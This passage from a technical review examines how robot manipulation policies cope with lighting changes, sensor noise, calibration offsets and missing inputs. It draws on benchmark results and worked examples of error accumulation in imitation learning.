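| Wrist camera, mean brightness (0–255) | 163 | 162 | 130 |
| Front camera, colour saturation | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Successes | | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The room light fell by a factor of 11.5, but the front camera's images became only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker. The success rate changed by −2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. The front camera's low-light images were closer in colour to the training recordings than its normal-light images were, even though the normal light matched the recordings in lux.

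In Cowling's dark room, the front images darkened by 0.02 and the wrist images by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Imitating that room with a brightness shift would therefore require roughly ImageNet-C's mildest level on the wrist camera and almost no shift on the front camera.

The policies received hardly any dark images, so the experiment does not show that they can work from them. Cowling did not lock the camera's exposure, and inferred its role from the images and from camera settings read afterwards. The low-light condition also differed in the colour and direction of the light and in the day of testing. A drop in success of 20 points or more is unlikely, but Cowling's analysis gives a 19% probability of a drop of at least 10 points.

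Not every setup can rely on its cameras to compensate for changes in lighting. When Fang and colleagues tested image repair in a dimmed room, the pictures still came out far darker than normal. In Cowling's own comparison of prediction error with real success, brighter light clearly affected whether policies started moving at all.

### Why older lighting results disagree

Two older studies reached different conclusions about light. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) found that lighting was among the most damaging of 14 changes to simulated scenes, along with the colour of the target object and distracting objects. The five methods tested lost between 30% and 50% of their success rate under individual changes, and at least 75% when all the changes applied at once. Xie and colleagues, who worked with a real robot, found that lighting was one of the easier changes. Their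 policy succeeded in 91.7% of attempts under familiar conditions, 83.3% in new light, 52.8% with a new table texture and 45.8% with a moved camera.

Cowling suggests that real cameras may explain part of this difference, since a simulator has no automatic exposure unless someone programs it. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Pumacay and colleagues varied the colour of three lamps from black to half intensity, so some of their scenes lost most of their direct light. Their learned policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task, while Xie and colleagues' policy trained on over 115,000, with random changes to brightness, contrast and colour, plus added noise and cutout. That policy might have handled new light well with any camera.

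Pumacay and colleagues also repeated four tasks on a real arm, under a spotlight that changed colour. The success rates of a policy trained on real data and one trained in simulation differed by no more than 5 points under coloured light. If real cameras removed most of the effect of lighting, the real arm should have done clearly better. But coloured light is a hard case for a camera, because automatic exposure corrects the amount of light and not its colour.

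### What ten attempts can show

Cowling accidentally ran one block of ten low-light attempts twice, ten minutes apart, with the same diffusion policy. The policy succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions. Two unrelated blocks with seven successes each would match at 5.8 positions on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Ten pairs are too few to prove that the outcomes were random, but a success at one position didn't guarantee another success there.

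Small tests can therefore miss large effects. Cowling simulated how often a standard significance test would detect a real drop:

| True success rate | 10 attempts per condition | 40 attempts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 70% falls to 40% | 12% | 72% |
| 70% falls to 20% | 43% | 100% |
| 50% falls to 0% | 62% | 100% |

If a policy normally succeeds in half its attempts, a tester who runs ten attempts per condition would miss its complete failure more than a third of the time.

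Many published results on real robots are no more certain. Xie and colleagues made 12 attempts in each setting, and their 83.3% success rate in new light appears to combine two settings, with 20 successes in 24 attempts. The 8-point drop from familiar conditions has an uncertainty of about 11 points, but the 46-point drop with a moved camera is far too large to be chance. *ΔWAM* reports tests under red and green lamps with three attempts per task and condition. On one task, π0.5's average progress score was 0.73 in ordinary light, 0.53 in red and 0.10 in green. These results suggest a problem with green light, but three attempts are too few to measure it.

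By the usual formula, detecting a fall in success rate from 70% to 60% with 80% power takes about 350 attempts per condition. Cowling's settings allow up to 50 seconds per attempt, including the reset, so the 700 attempts across two conditions could take almost ten hours for one policy and one change. A simulator can run many attempts in parallel.

### Faults that come together

Most corruption tests apply one fault at a time, but in a camera one fault often causes another. Suppose a camera exposes each frame for 5 milliseconds, and the light then falls by a factor of 11.5. At 30 frames per second, the exposure cannot exceed 33 milliseconds, which is 6.7 times longer. To keep the average brightness the same, the camera has to amplify the signal by the remaining factor of 1.7. A gripper that crosses the image at 200 pixels per second now smears over 6.7 pixels instead of one. Each frame also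 collects 1.7 times less light, so random variation in the light grows by a factor of about 1.3 relative to the signal. A test that only darkens the image would leave out the blur and noise, and would show the policy darker images than the camera produces.

Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, make this objection to standard corruption tests and offer an alternative. They draw a graph of which faults cause which others, and compute the severity γ of each fault i from the faults that cause it:

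γ_i = f_i(γ of its causes, ε_i)

Here f_i is a rule that the tester chooses and ε_i is a random part. Severity can then take any value instead of five fixed levels, and how the tester draws it can greatly affect the results. One network that Drenkow and Unberath tested, which divides an image into separate objects, scored 31 or 47 out of 100 under motion blur, depending on whether all severities were equally likely. They tested only vision networks, so their work shows how to build linked corruptions but not how these affect a robot.

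Standard corruptions also ignore distance. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, point out that uniform motion blur smears near and far objects equally, while a moving camera smears near ones more. Their fog follows the physics of light in a uniform medium, so an object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−βd) of its contrast. With β = 0.5 per metre, a cup half a metre away keeps 78% and a wall four metres away keeps 14%. Uniform motion blur is even less realistic for a fixed scene camera, where only the moving arm should blur, because it also smears the stationary cup.

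Cowling's measurements give little support to the claim that dim light leads to blur, at least on that arm. After allowing for the darker image, the wrist camera's pictures were as sharp in low light as in normal light, and the front camera's were slightly sharper. The front camera may have had more exposure time than it needed, or the arm may have moved too slowly for a longer exposure to matter. Cowling could not measure the noise because video compression had removed most of it from the recordings.

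Faults that occur together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of changes. It succeeded 82.1% of the time under altered lighting, 71.5% under sensor noise and 54.0% under both. If each change had removed the same fraction of successes regardless of the other, the combined rate would have been about 60%. The interaction was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 pairs.

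Xie and colleagues found the opposite. In 16 of 21 simulated pairs of changes, success under both changes was within 6% of success under the more harmful one alone. Different measures don't fully explain the disagreement, because by Xie and colleagues' measure, lighting and sensor noise together left OpenVLA-OFT 24% below its result under sensor noise alone. The difference may come from training, since Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in several varied environments.

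Both studies combined independent changes. Fang and colleagues' test in a dim room with added noise is closer to a linked fault. π0.5 always failed there, although it had coped well with artificial darkening alone. The room was darker than the artificial version, so the noise may not account for the whole difference. Still, testing only with artificial darkening would have greatly overestimated π0.5's performance in the dim room.

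### The case for keeping the tests

Corruption tests take little compute. Even the depth-based blur that Kar and colleagues use takes under a second for 128 images on one graphics card, compared with about half a second for the ordinary version. They also report that the weaknesses it exposes agree well with those found using photorealistic images, which take more compute to produce. This agreement supports testing with realistic corruptions, but it supports testing with a uniform blur only indirectly.

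The tests are also repeatable. A tester can apply the same noise level next year to a policy that doesn't exist yet, but can't recreate the daylight of a particular morning. With enough runs in a simulator, testers can detect differences of a few points that would take days to confirm on a real arm.

Artificial corruptions also make failures easier to diagnose. When a policy fails from a new starting pose, it may have misjudged where the cup is, or it may never have learned a path from there. When only the observations are corrupted, any increase in failures must come from how the policy handles them. Pumacay and colleagues found a close match between simulation and reality, but this doesn't settle the value of corruption tests because they changed the simulated scene, not the pixels. Fu and colleagues made a more direct check by putting oil on a real lens. Ranked by how much their performance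 dropped, three policies came in the same order under the oil as under software blur.

These replies justify using corruption tests to study perception, but not to forecast how often a robot will fail in use. For a forecast, a tester can record the workspace in the worst light expected, with the camera settings that will be used in deployment, and compare the brightness, colour, sharpness and noise with those of the training images. The tester can then apply all the measured changes together as the corruption, instead of choosing one from a severity table. Cowling recommends reporting the camera settings along with the lux, and locking the exposure at its training value to test whether the policy itself tolerates different light. A test of the whole robot should leave the exposure automatic.

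## Whether robust policies resist corruption or ignore the input

A robustness test can mislead even when the corruption exactly matches a real fault. If noise in the joint readings doesn't change a policy's success rate, the policy may be filtering out the noise, or it may never have used those readings. A policy that ignores its joint readings is unaffected by faults in them, but it can't fall back on them when a camera fails.

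Suppose a robot can estimate its hand's position from the image, with a typical error of 5 mm, and from its joint sensors, with an independent error of 2 mm. The most accurate combination gives the joint estimate a weight of

w = σ²_image / (σ²_image + σ²_joint) = 25 / (25 + 4) = 86%

If a fault adds 50 mm of noise to the joint estimate, the best weight on that estimate falls to 1%. A policy that resists the corruption would lower the weight from 86% to about 1% when the noise appears, while a policy that ignores the joints would always keep it near zero. Both would perform equally well under the noise, so telling them apart requires testing how they respond to good readings.

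### Noise in the reported hand pose

LIBERO-RIG, the hardware-fault benchmark by Cui and colleagues, keeps LIBERO's tasks fixed and changes the robot in 11 ways, such as moving its cameras, slowing its control loop or wearing down its gripper pads. Each change has five severity levels, with 500 episodes for each combination of suite, change and level. For the eight VLAs tested on all four suites, average success fell from 93.2% without faults to 76.7% at the third level and 50.9% at the fifth.

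Noise in the reported hand pose was the exception. At the third level (10 mm and 2°), average success was 93.1%, compared with 44.8% when the scene camera moved. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies rely on vision. But two of the eight never receive the state at all. The table shows success rates in percent at the fifth level, 50 mm and 8°:

| | Listed as receiving the state | Clean | Noisy | Change |
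|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | yes | 96.9 | 96.8 | −0.1 |
| OFT-Plus | yes | 97.0 | 96.1 | −0.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | yes | 97.3 | 95.8 | −1.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | yes | 96.6 | 94.7 | −1.9 |
| π0 | yes | 91.9 | 87.9 | −4.0 |
| X-VLA | yes | 97.6 | 77.7 | −19.9 |
| MolmoAct | no | 84.5 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| NORA | no | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA (long tasks only) | no | 95.0 | 97.2 | +2.2 |

Altering the state could not have affected MolmoAct or NORA, because their software never passes it to the network. The same is true of LingBot-VA, so its 2.2-point gain must have another cause. Cui and colleagues therefore don't interpret differences of that size. Only π0 and X-VLA show a clear loss.

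NORA also doesn't use the wrist camera, so it looks robust when that camera is moved. With the wrist camera twisted by 15° and shifted by 30 mm, NORA succeeded 84% of the time and π0.5 only 19%. But NORA depends entirely on the scene camera. When that camera was moved, NORA's success rate averaged 11.6% over the five levels of movement, against 74.2% for π0.5.

X-VLA does use the state. It outputs absolute hand positions, whereas the others output displacements from the current position, so it needs the hand's current position as input. Even so, it succeeded about 97% of the time with 10 mm of noise and 94% with 20 mm. If the test had stopped at 10 mm, X-VLA would have looked like one of the policies that don't need the state. Some of its loss at 50 mm may also come from infrequent observation. X-VLA carries out 30 actions before its next observation and π0.5 only five, so fresh errors have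 more chances to average out with π0.5.

Using the state may also help a policy correct for faults in the arm's movement. When the benchmark rotated the direction in which the arm carried out its commands, X-VLA succeeded 96.8% of the time and π0.5 75.1%, averaged over the five levels. A policy that aims at an absolute position can keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in displacements can add up. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in their training data.

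### The first-action test

Cui and colleagues also measured whether the noise changed what the policies did. At the first step of an episode the arm hasn't moved, so the images are identical with and without noise in the state s. Any change in the action must then come from the corrupted numbers:

d = ‖π(image, s + ε) − π(image, s)‖

Later in the episode, a different action would already have moved the arm and changed the images.

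Under the strongest noise, X-VLA's first action changed by 0.436. OpenVLA-OFT's changed by 0.023, about 7% of the length of a typical action. π0.5's changed by 0.019, which is no more than the difference between two of its own random samples for the same observation. (X-VLA's figure isn't on quite the same scale, because its actions are positions and not displacements.)

The π0.5 result shows that the state had little effect, but it doesn't show why. The test would miss a change smaller than the sampling noise, and a network that never received the state would give the same result. Computing both actions from the same random sample would make the test much more sensitive. The test also covers only one moment, before the robot has touched anything, and a policy might need the state later, for example to time its grasp.

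The evidence is better for OpenVLA-OFT. Cui and colleagues froze its reported pose or replaced it with random values, and success on the Spatial suite stayed at its usual 97.0%. A filter can't recover a pose from random values, so the policy evidently doesn't need the reported pose on that suite.

### What a task needs and what a policy uses

Removing the state can have a much larger effect than adding noise to it. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) presents a small VLA that generates its actions in a single step, and compares versions that lack one input. The figures are success rates in percent on LIBERO, from 500 episodes each:

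| Suite | All inputs | No image | No wrist camera | No state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4 | 82.2 | 92.2 | 33.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 18.2 |
| Goal | 96.8 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| Long | 85.2 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 2.0 |

The version without the state was as accurate as the full one on recorded demonstrations and failed only in closed loop. The researchers took 18 of its failed runs on the Object suite, restored the simulator to the moment just before the grasp, and let each version continue twice from each. The full version succeeded in 94% of these attempts and the version without the state in 6%, so the situations were still recoverable with the state. *Let It Be Simple* tentatively suggests that the images contain most of the information about where the arm is, but the state makes the right action easier to learn.

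This doesn't contradict the results from LIBERO-RIG. The policies are different, and a noisy pose still gives a rough position. LIBERO-RIG also leaves the gripper reading clean, while removing the state removes that reading too. Many of the failures without the state were failed grasps, so the gripper reading may matter most.

The Object suite also shows that a policy can depend on an input that the task hardly requires. Its layout is always the same, so the version without the image still succeeded 96% of the time. Yet VLA-Adapter, StableVLA's baseline, failed every attempt there under strong Gaussian blur.

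Raffin and colleagues found the same thing in simulated runners. They built a controller that moves the joints in a preset rhythm and reads no sensors. It did respectably on five locomotion tasks, so a decent score doesn't require any of the sensors. But a standard reinforcement-learning agent got much worse when they added noise to just the first sensor. An agent trained with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on that sensor learned to disregard it and coped well.

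Ignoring the sensor worked well there because the agent lost little by it. But training on noisy readings could also teach a policy to ignore a sensor that the robot will later need. If the image and the joint sensors give the same information in training, and only the joint readings are noisy, the policy can lower its error by relying on the image alone. It would then pass every test of joint noise but be unable to use the joint readings when it is too dark for the camera.

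A policy can also use an input even when removing it doesn't change the success rate. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7% of attempts when objects were missing from the wrist camera's view, whether or not it had proprioception. But unwanted contacts occurred in 9.5% of time steps with proprioception and 12.6% without it, a benefit that the success rate was too low to show.

### Training with whole inputs missing

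To train a policy that uses several inputs without depending on any one of them, a trainer can remove whole inputs at random during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) called this Sensor Dropout in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*. Their simulated race car, trained by reinforcement learning, had a camera, a laser scanner and a set of physical readings such as speed and position. Training picked at random among the seven combinations that keep at least one of these three sensors on.

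When a sensor is off, the software scales up the features from the others to keep the total input similar. Camera features made up 87.9% of the total, so without the camera the rest were multiplied by about 8.3. The car could still drive with both the camera and the laser off when its policy was trained with Sensor Dropout. Policies trained without it did far worse once they lost the camera. The test covered only failures that had already been detected, which are easier to handle than a sensor that silently gives wrong readings.

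Sensor Dropout also made the car rely more evenly on its sensors. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the car's actions responded to small changes in the camera image and in the readings from the other two sensors. For one of their two learning algorithms, the ratio of the two responses on test tracks was 1.72 without Sensor Dropout and 1.09 with it, so the car hadn't become robust by ignoring a sensor. Under noise, its score fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a system that switched between three single-sensor policies. That system was built differently, so Sensor Dropout may not explain the whole gap.

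Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SLA*, used the method on a VLA for a different purpose. They worried that the state offers a shortcut: the policy could learn that a certain arm position always comes before closing the gripper, and close it whether or not an object is there. They therefore left the state out of a random share of the training samples. Starting from one pretrained model, they fine-tuned a separate version for each share and tested it on 50 two-armed RoboTwin tasks. The figures are success rates in percent:

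| Samples without the state | Familiar scenes | Randomised scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 20.7 | 38.1 |
| 25% | 86.0 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 41.3 | 53.9 |
| 75% | 72.1 | 51.6 | 61.9 |
| 100% | 62.4 | 50.9 | 56.7 |

Omitting the state from a quarter of the samples raised average success by 41 points, but other policies may not gain as much. The version without dropout did unusually badly, whereas the ordinary π0.5, from which this model descends, scored 58.3% on the same benchmark. Success also fell by 25 points between 25% and 50% dropout, then rose by 8 points between 50% and 75%. Each score in the first two columns comes from 5,000 attempts, so chance in the tests can't explain these changes, but differences between training runs might. The tests changed the scenes, not the state, so they don't show how the policy copes with faulty joint readings.

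### How much the state is worth

A more controlled comparison found a much smaller effect. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of π0.5 on simulated kitchen tasks, with the same data and nearly the same training budget. One version received no proprioceptive state, and the others received it in one of five ways, such as text in the instruction, extra input to the vision-language model, or input to the part that generates actions.

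On 45 simple tasks, the version without the state succeeded 54.6% of the time, and the five versions with it succeeded between 55.7% and 57.7% of the time. Only the text version's gain was clearly larger than chance, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.1 points. Text helped most with picking and placing (7.0 points). Input to the vision-language model helped most with doors and drawers (6.1 points) but slightly reduced success with knobs and switches.

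On longer tasks, the state helped more when the policy could see how it had changed. Across 20 tasks with several stages, the success rate was 28.4% without the state and 39.0% when the action generator received the last eight states. It was only 30.8% when all eight were copies of the current state, so most of the gain came from seeing how the state changed.

Zhao and colleagues found that a policy that always had the state did slightly better than one that never had it, while Li and colleagues found that it did 19 points worse. The training data may explain the difference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task in uncluttered scenes, where the arm's position may be enough to identify the next movement. Zhao and colleagues' kitchen tasks varied the room and the robot's starting position, which makes that shortcut less reliable. Their setup is the better guide to how useful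 the state is, but it didn't include partial dropout, so it doesn't show whether a rate of 25% would have helped there too.

### Controls that separate the two explanations

The most direct control is to remove the input. Training a new policy without the input shows whether the task needs it, while replacing the input, often with zeros, in a trained policy shows whether that policy uses it. However, the replacement may be unlike anything in the training data, so the policy could fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the policy makes little use of the real readings.

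Swapping in the readings from another episode, as *PredVLA* did, avoids this. The loss in that test was small on two LIBERO suites and very large on a third, so one policy's dependence on the same input can vary widely. The swapped readings should come from a different stage of the task, because if every episode starts from the same pose, swapping the first readings changes almost nothing.

Measuring the change in the action can reveal an effect that doesn't show up in the success rate. Zhao and colleagues switched off the state in 180 situations, keeping the image, instruction and random sample the same, and measured how much the action changed and whether the state moved it towards the expert's. In the version that fed a single state to the action generator, the state clearly changed the action, but in a direction almost at right angles to the expert's (a cosine of 0.08). This fits that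 version's gain of only 1.1 points on the simple tasks. With eight states, the cosine was 0.27.

The timing of the measurement matters too. Zhao and colleagues replaced the recent states with copies of the current one in a task that involved putting down two items and then closing a cabinet. The action changed about five times as much when the robot was moving between stages as it did within a stage, so a test at the first step alone would miss this difference.

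If neither removing nor swapping an input changes the actions at any stage, the policy is ignoring it. If swapping lowers success but noise doesn't, the policy uses the input and tolerates that level of noise. If swapping changes the actions but the robot still succeeds, the policy uses the input, but its other sensors let it correct the mistake before it causes a failure.

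## Whether one-step sensitivity predicts failure over a whole task

Researchers can quickly measure how much a corrupted reading changes a single action, because the robot doesn't have to carry out the task. But a policy acts hundreds of times in an episode, and two corruptions that change one action equally can leave the robot in very different places by the end.

### A hand that moves a fifth of the way

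Suppose a robot hand moves along a line, and at each step covers a fraction k = 0.2 of the distance to where it perceives its target. If the perceived position is wrong by e_t, the hand's error d_t, its distance from the true target, follows

d_(t+1) = (1 − k) d_t + k e_t

A reading that is wrong by 10 mm shifts the next move by 2 mm, whatever caused the error. The effect after that depends on how long the error lasts.

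A lasting 10 mm offset in the reading, such as a calibration error, adds 2 mm to the hand's position error d at every step, while 80% of the previous error remains. The hand is 2 mm off after one step and 8.9 mm off after ten. Its error approaches 10 mm, the same size as the offset in the reading, because d = 0.8d + 2 when d = 10.

Fresh noise partly cancels out. Each step multiplies the variance v of the hand's error by (1 − k)² and adds k²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The two effects balance when

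v = (1 − k)² v + k²σ², so v = kσ²/(2 − k)

With σ = 10 mm, v is 11.1 mm² and the typical error is 3.3 mm.

Tumma and colleagues added an offset with a random sign to the runner's state vector with probability 0.1. If a 10 mm offset applied this way gets a new sign each time, its average is zero and its variance is 0.1 × 10², or 10 mm². The formula then gives a typical error of about 1.1 mm. Fresh noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 mm would produce the same error, so this kind of offset acts like mild noise.

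Tumma and colleagues do not say how often they drew the sign. Drawing it once per episode would make little difference in this example, because the offset would still be absent 90% of the time:

| Error in the perceived position | Typical settled error of the hand |
|---|---|
| Lasting offset of 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Noise of 10 mm, with a correlation of 0.78 between steps | 6.9 mm |
| Fresh noise of 10 mm | 3.3 mm |
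| Offset of 10 mm with p = 0.1, one sign per episode | 1.4 mm |
| Offset of 10 mm with p = 0.1, fresh sign each time | 1.1 mm |

A good score on their offset test is therefore weak evidence that a policy can cope with a badly calibrated sensor.

Halving k to 0.1 halves the effect of a bad reading on the hand's next move and lowers the error from fresh noise to 2.3 mm. Under a lasting offset, the hand still ends up 10 mm off, but it takes longer to get there.

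### How much a policy trusts a noisy reading

Malili studied this difference in imitation policies that work without a camera. Malili trained diffusion policies and plain feedforward networks on human demonstrations of Square (the nut task) and Can (picking up a can and putting it in its place), with fresh Gaussian noise added to the object's position.

A policy trained this way has a second clue to where the object is. The person giving the demonstrations could see the object and steered towards it, so the position of the hand hints at the position of the object. Malili calls the estimate that a policy can make from its clean inputs an anchor. If the anchor m has an error variance of V and the noisy reading y has an error variance of s², the most accurate combination follows the same rule as for a camera and joint sensors:

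estimate = m + α(y − m), with α = V/(V + s²)

The weight α is 1 if the policy follows the reading completely and 0 if it ignores it.

V is hard to find. The classical method, errors-in-variables regression, estimates it from the demonstrations. A linear model that predicts the nut's position from the hand's position and the gripper opening is typically wrong by about 30 mm. With 12 mm of noise in the reading, α should be 900/(900 + 144), or 0.86. In the diffusion policies, α was 0.23, which implies an anchor accurate to about 6.5 mm.

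Malili therefore measured V from a trained policy, in three steps:

1. Take recorded situations from 40 demonstrations, all before the grasp, and shift the object reading by 5 mm in each direction.
2. Measure how much the policy's action changes, and compare this with the change in a policy trained without noise. The ratio is α.
3. Rearrange the formula to get V = s²α/(1 − α).

For diffusion policies trained on Can with 12 mm of noise, α was about 0.25, so V was 144 × 0.25/0.75, or 48 mm². If V stays the same, a policy trained with 24 mm of noise should have an α of 48/(48 + 576), or 0.08. The measured value was 0.087.

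Malili made ten such predictions, with a separate V for each direction and moment, and recorded them before training the policies that would test them:

| Task and policy | Training noise | Measured α | Anchor formula | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, feedforward | 6 mm | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.959 |
| Square, feedforward | 24 mm | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.597 |
| Square, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.431 | 0.525 | 0.960 |
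| Square, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.598 |
| Can, feedforward | 6 mm | 0.814 | 0.849 | 0.941 |
| Can, feedforward | 24 mm | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.551 |
| Can, diffusion | 6 mm | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.946 |
| Can, diffusion | 9 mm | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.888 |
| Can, diffusion | 18 mm | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.683 |
| Can, diffusion | 24 mm | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.564 |

The mean error was 0.025 for the anchor formula and 0.37 for the classical one. This is strong evidence against the classical estimate of V, but the test was not designed to rule out other smooth curves that pass through the 12 mm measurement. The method also has to start from one trained policy, so it can't predict α from the demonstrations alone.

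A policy could also have a low α because training led it to treat the noise as larger than it was. It would then shrink every object position towards the average, even when the reading was perfect. On a scale where −1 means ignoring the object's position completely, this explanation predicts a bias between −0.37 and −0.75. The measured bias was between −0.003 and −0.052, which rules out this explanation.

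The small V seems to be partly due to overfitting. With 12 mm of noise, the feedforward network had an α of 0.36 after training on 50 demonstrations and 0.60 after training on 200. With few demonstrations, a network can learn a tighter link between hand and object than really exists, so it relies too much on the hand's position.

### The discount disappears when the policy steers

The hand's position is a good clue to the object's location only while someone who knows that location is steering the hand. Once the policy is in control, the hand's position reflects the policy's own earlier estimates.

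Suppose the object reading is wrong by 10 mm throughout an episode and α is 0.25. The first estimate is off by 2.5 mm, so the hand starts moving towards the wrong place, which also shifts the anchor. If the anchor followed the estimate completely, the error would grow as in the worked example, with k = 0.25. Successive estimates would be off by 2.5, 4.4, 5.8 and 6.8 mm, and eventually by 10 mm.

Malili gives a more general argument. Until the gripper touches the object, a lasting 10 mm offset gives the policy exactly the same inputs as an object that really is 10 mm further along. A policy that can follow a moved object must therefore also follow the offset.

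To test this, Malili ran the policies with a lasting offset of 10 mm in either direction and recorded where the hand was when the gripper first started to close. Of 24 policies trained with noise, 15 were competent enough and had a low enough α for the test to be informative. All 15 followed the offset more than α implied. Eight met the criterion for following it fully, which required at least 80% of the response of a policy trained without noise, and the other seven followed it partly. Malili had predicted that all would follow it fully, and so counted the result as mixed.

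Following the offset only partly did not really protect the feedforward networks. When Malili moved the object itself by 10 mm and gave the networks correct readings, they responded almost exactly as they had to the offset. The three that had only partly followed the offset also followed the real object only 60% to 81% of the way. Nobody has run this check on the diffusion policies, so the four that partly followed the offset may have had some protection.

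### Low sensitivity went with low success

Among the diffusion policies, those with a lower α did worse even with perfect readings:

| Noise in training | Success on Can | Success on Square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% |
| 6 mm | 88% | 70% |
| 12 mm | 65% | 43% |
| 24 mm | 22% | 43% |

Lower one-step sensitivity therefore predicted more failures, the opposite of what a tester might expect. The policies whose actions changed least when the reading was wrong failed most, probably because they also responded too little when the reading was right.

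Malili noticed this pattern after the fact and then tested it on new diffusion policies, trained on Can with 9 and 18 mm of noise. A curve fitted to the earlier policies predicted success rates of 76.0% and 40.2% from the new policies' measured α. The new policies succeeded in 75.8% and 37.5% of 120 attempts each. A curve based on the training noise alone was about as accurate, predicting 74.7% and 39.7%, so the test doesn't show that low α causes the failures. Separating the effect of α from that of training noise would require policies with different values of α at the same noise level, for example from different numbers of demonstrations.

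With 12 mm of fresh noise in the reading, diffusion policies trained with noise did no better at any setting than those trained on clean positions. By contrast, the feedforward networks' success depended only weakly on α. Training them with noise raised their success under noise on Square by 17 to 30 points.

The loss on clean readings contrasts with the result in RobustVLA, where training on corrupted images lowered success on clean images by less than one percentage point. A noisy image usually shows where the object is, and averaging neighbouring pixels can recover its position. A noisy position reading has no neighbours to average with, so a policy that acts on one reading at a time can only rely on its anchor.

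All these results come from simulation, with Gaussian noise and two training runs per setting. Real tracking errors depend on the viewpoint and on what blocks the view. Malili also measured α only before the grasp. It is an open question whether the formula holds for policies that work from images.

### Noise against a constant shift on a robot hand

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* makes the most direct comparison of noise with a lasting offset, but its policies were trained in simulation with reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. They control a 22-joint hand that must fit two parts together, such as a cap onto a marker pen. Each policy receives the joint angles and an estimate of where the two parts are, and uses a recurrent network to carry information from earlier steps.

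On the marker task, the researchers compared noise of 3 cm with a constant shift of 3 cm, to which they added the 1 cm of noise used in training. They measured a reward for bringing the parts together:

| Marker task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full policy, as reported before the noise tests | 1,280 |
| Noise of 3 cm | 964 |
| Constant shift of 3 cm, plus noise of 1 cm | 671 |
| Separate policy without position estimates | 338 |

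The policy kept about 75% of its reward under the noise and 52% under the shift. On another task, pushing a plunger into a syringe, larger shifts in the position estimates lowered the reward below that of a policy that received no position estimates.

The direction of the result agrees with the worked example, but *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the policy was trained on position estimates with fresh noise at every step and no lasting shift. A policy trained with a different shift in each episode might have learned to correct for it by detecting when the fingers touched the parts.

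### When errors grow

In the worked example, each step multiplies any existing error by 0.8. If one bad reading displaces the hand by 2 mm, 0.2 mm of that error remains ten steps later. If each step instead multiplied errors by 1.05, the same 2 mm would grow to 26 cm after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow like this even when the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Stable here means that the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially. The sensors in their analysis are perfect, so the errors come only from imperfect copying. They constructed a family of tasks in which a policy can match the expert with a small error ε on the expert's own data. Yet for any learning method that uses only the demonstrations and produces a simple policy,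 at least one of the tasks has an error over H steps of at least

constant × min(1.05^H · ε, cap)

A simple policy is one that responds smoothly to the current state alone, with any randomness independent of the state.

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one version, an error in a direction absent from the expert's demonstrations is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second, where a is the policy's response to that error. A response of −1.4 removes the error in the first system but multiplies it by −2.3 in the second. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so the error grows by 15% per step in both. The first system is stable when left alone, because a link to a second direction of movement stops its errors from growing. Copying the expert cancels that link, so the system would be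 unstable with a = 0.

Earlier theory was more reassuring because it assumed that a policy could usually choose exactly the expert's action. The Seaquest player can do this because it picks from a short list of moves, but a policy that outputs continuous motor commands will almost never match the expert exactly.

The theorem describes a worst case that robots may seldom meet. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction, the policy performed worse over full runs as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. But random actions did better than any of the learned policies in that simulation because the system settles down by itself, which is rare in real robot tasks.

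Simchowitz and colleagues also show when errors stay bounded. Suppose that the policy and the system together are stable, with the effect of a disturbance after t steps at most Cρ^t times its original size, where ρ is below 1. Suppose also that the policy's action changes by at most L per unit change in the state. The extra cost over the whole task is then at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × total error on the expert's data

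For the hand in the worked example, C = 1, ρ = 0.8 and L = 0.2, so the factor is 11, however long the task is.

By the same reasoning, a reading error of size b changes each action by at most L·b, and the effects of those changes add up to at most C·L·b/(1 − ρ). For the hand with a 10 mm offset, this bound is 0.2 × 10/0.2, or 10 mm, exactly the error it settles at. A one-step test measures L but not ρ, which can change when L does. When the hand's sensitivity falls from 0.2 to 0.1, ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the bound is still 10 mm. Similarly, the singular-value argument for low-rank networks covers how an error spreads through the network's memory but not through the environment.

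### Acting several times on one observation

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before using a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can stop errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback, even though the policy can't correct itself while carrying out those actions.

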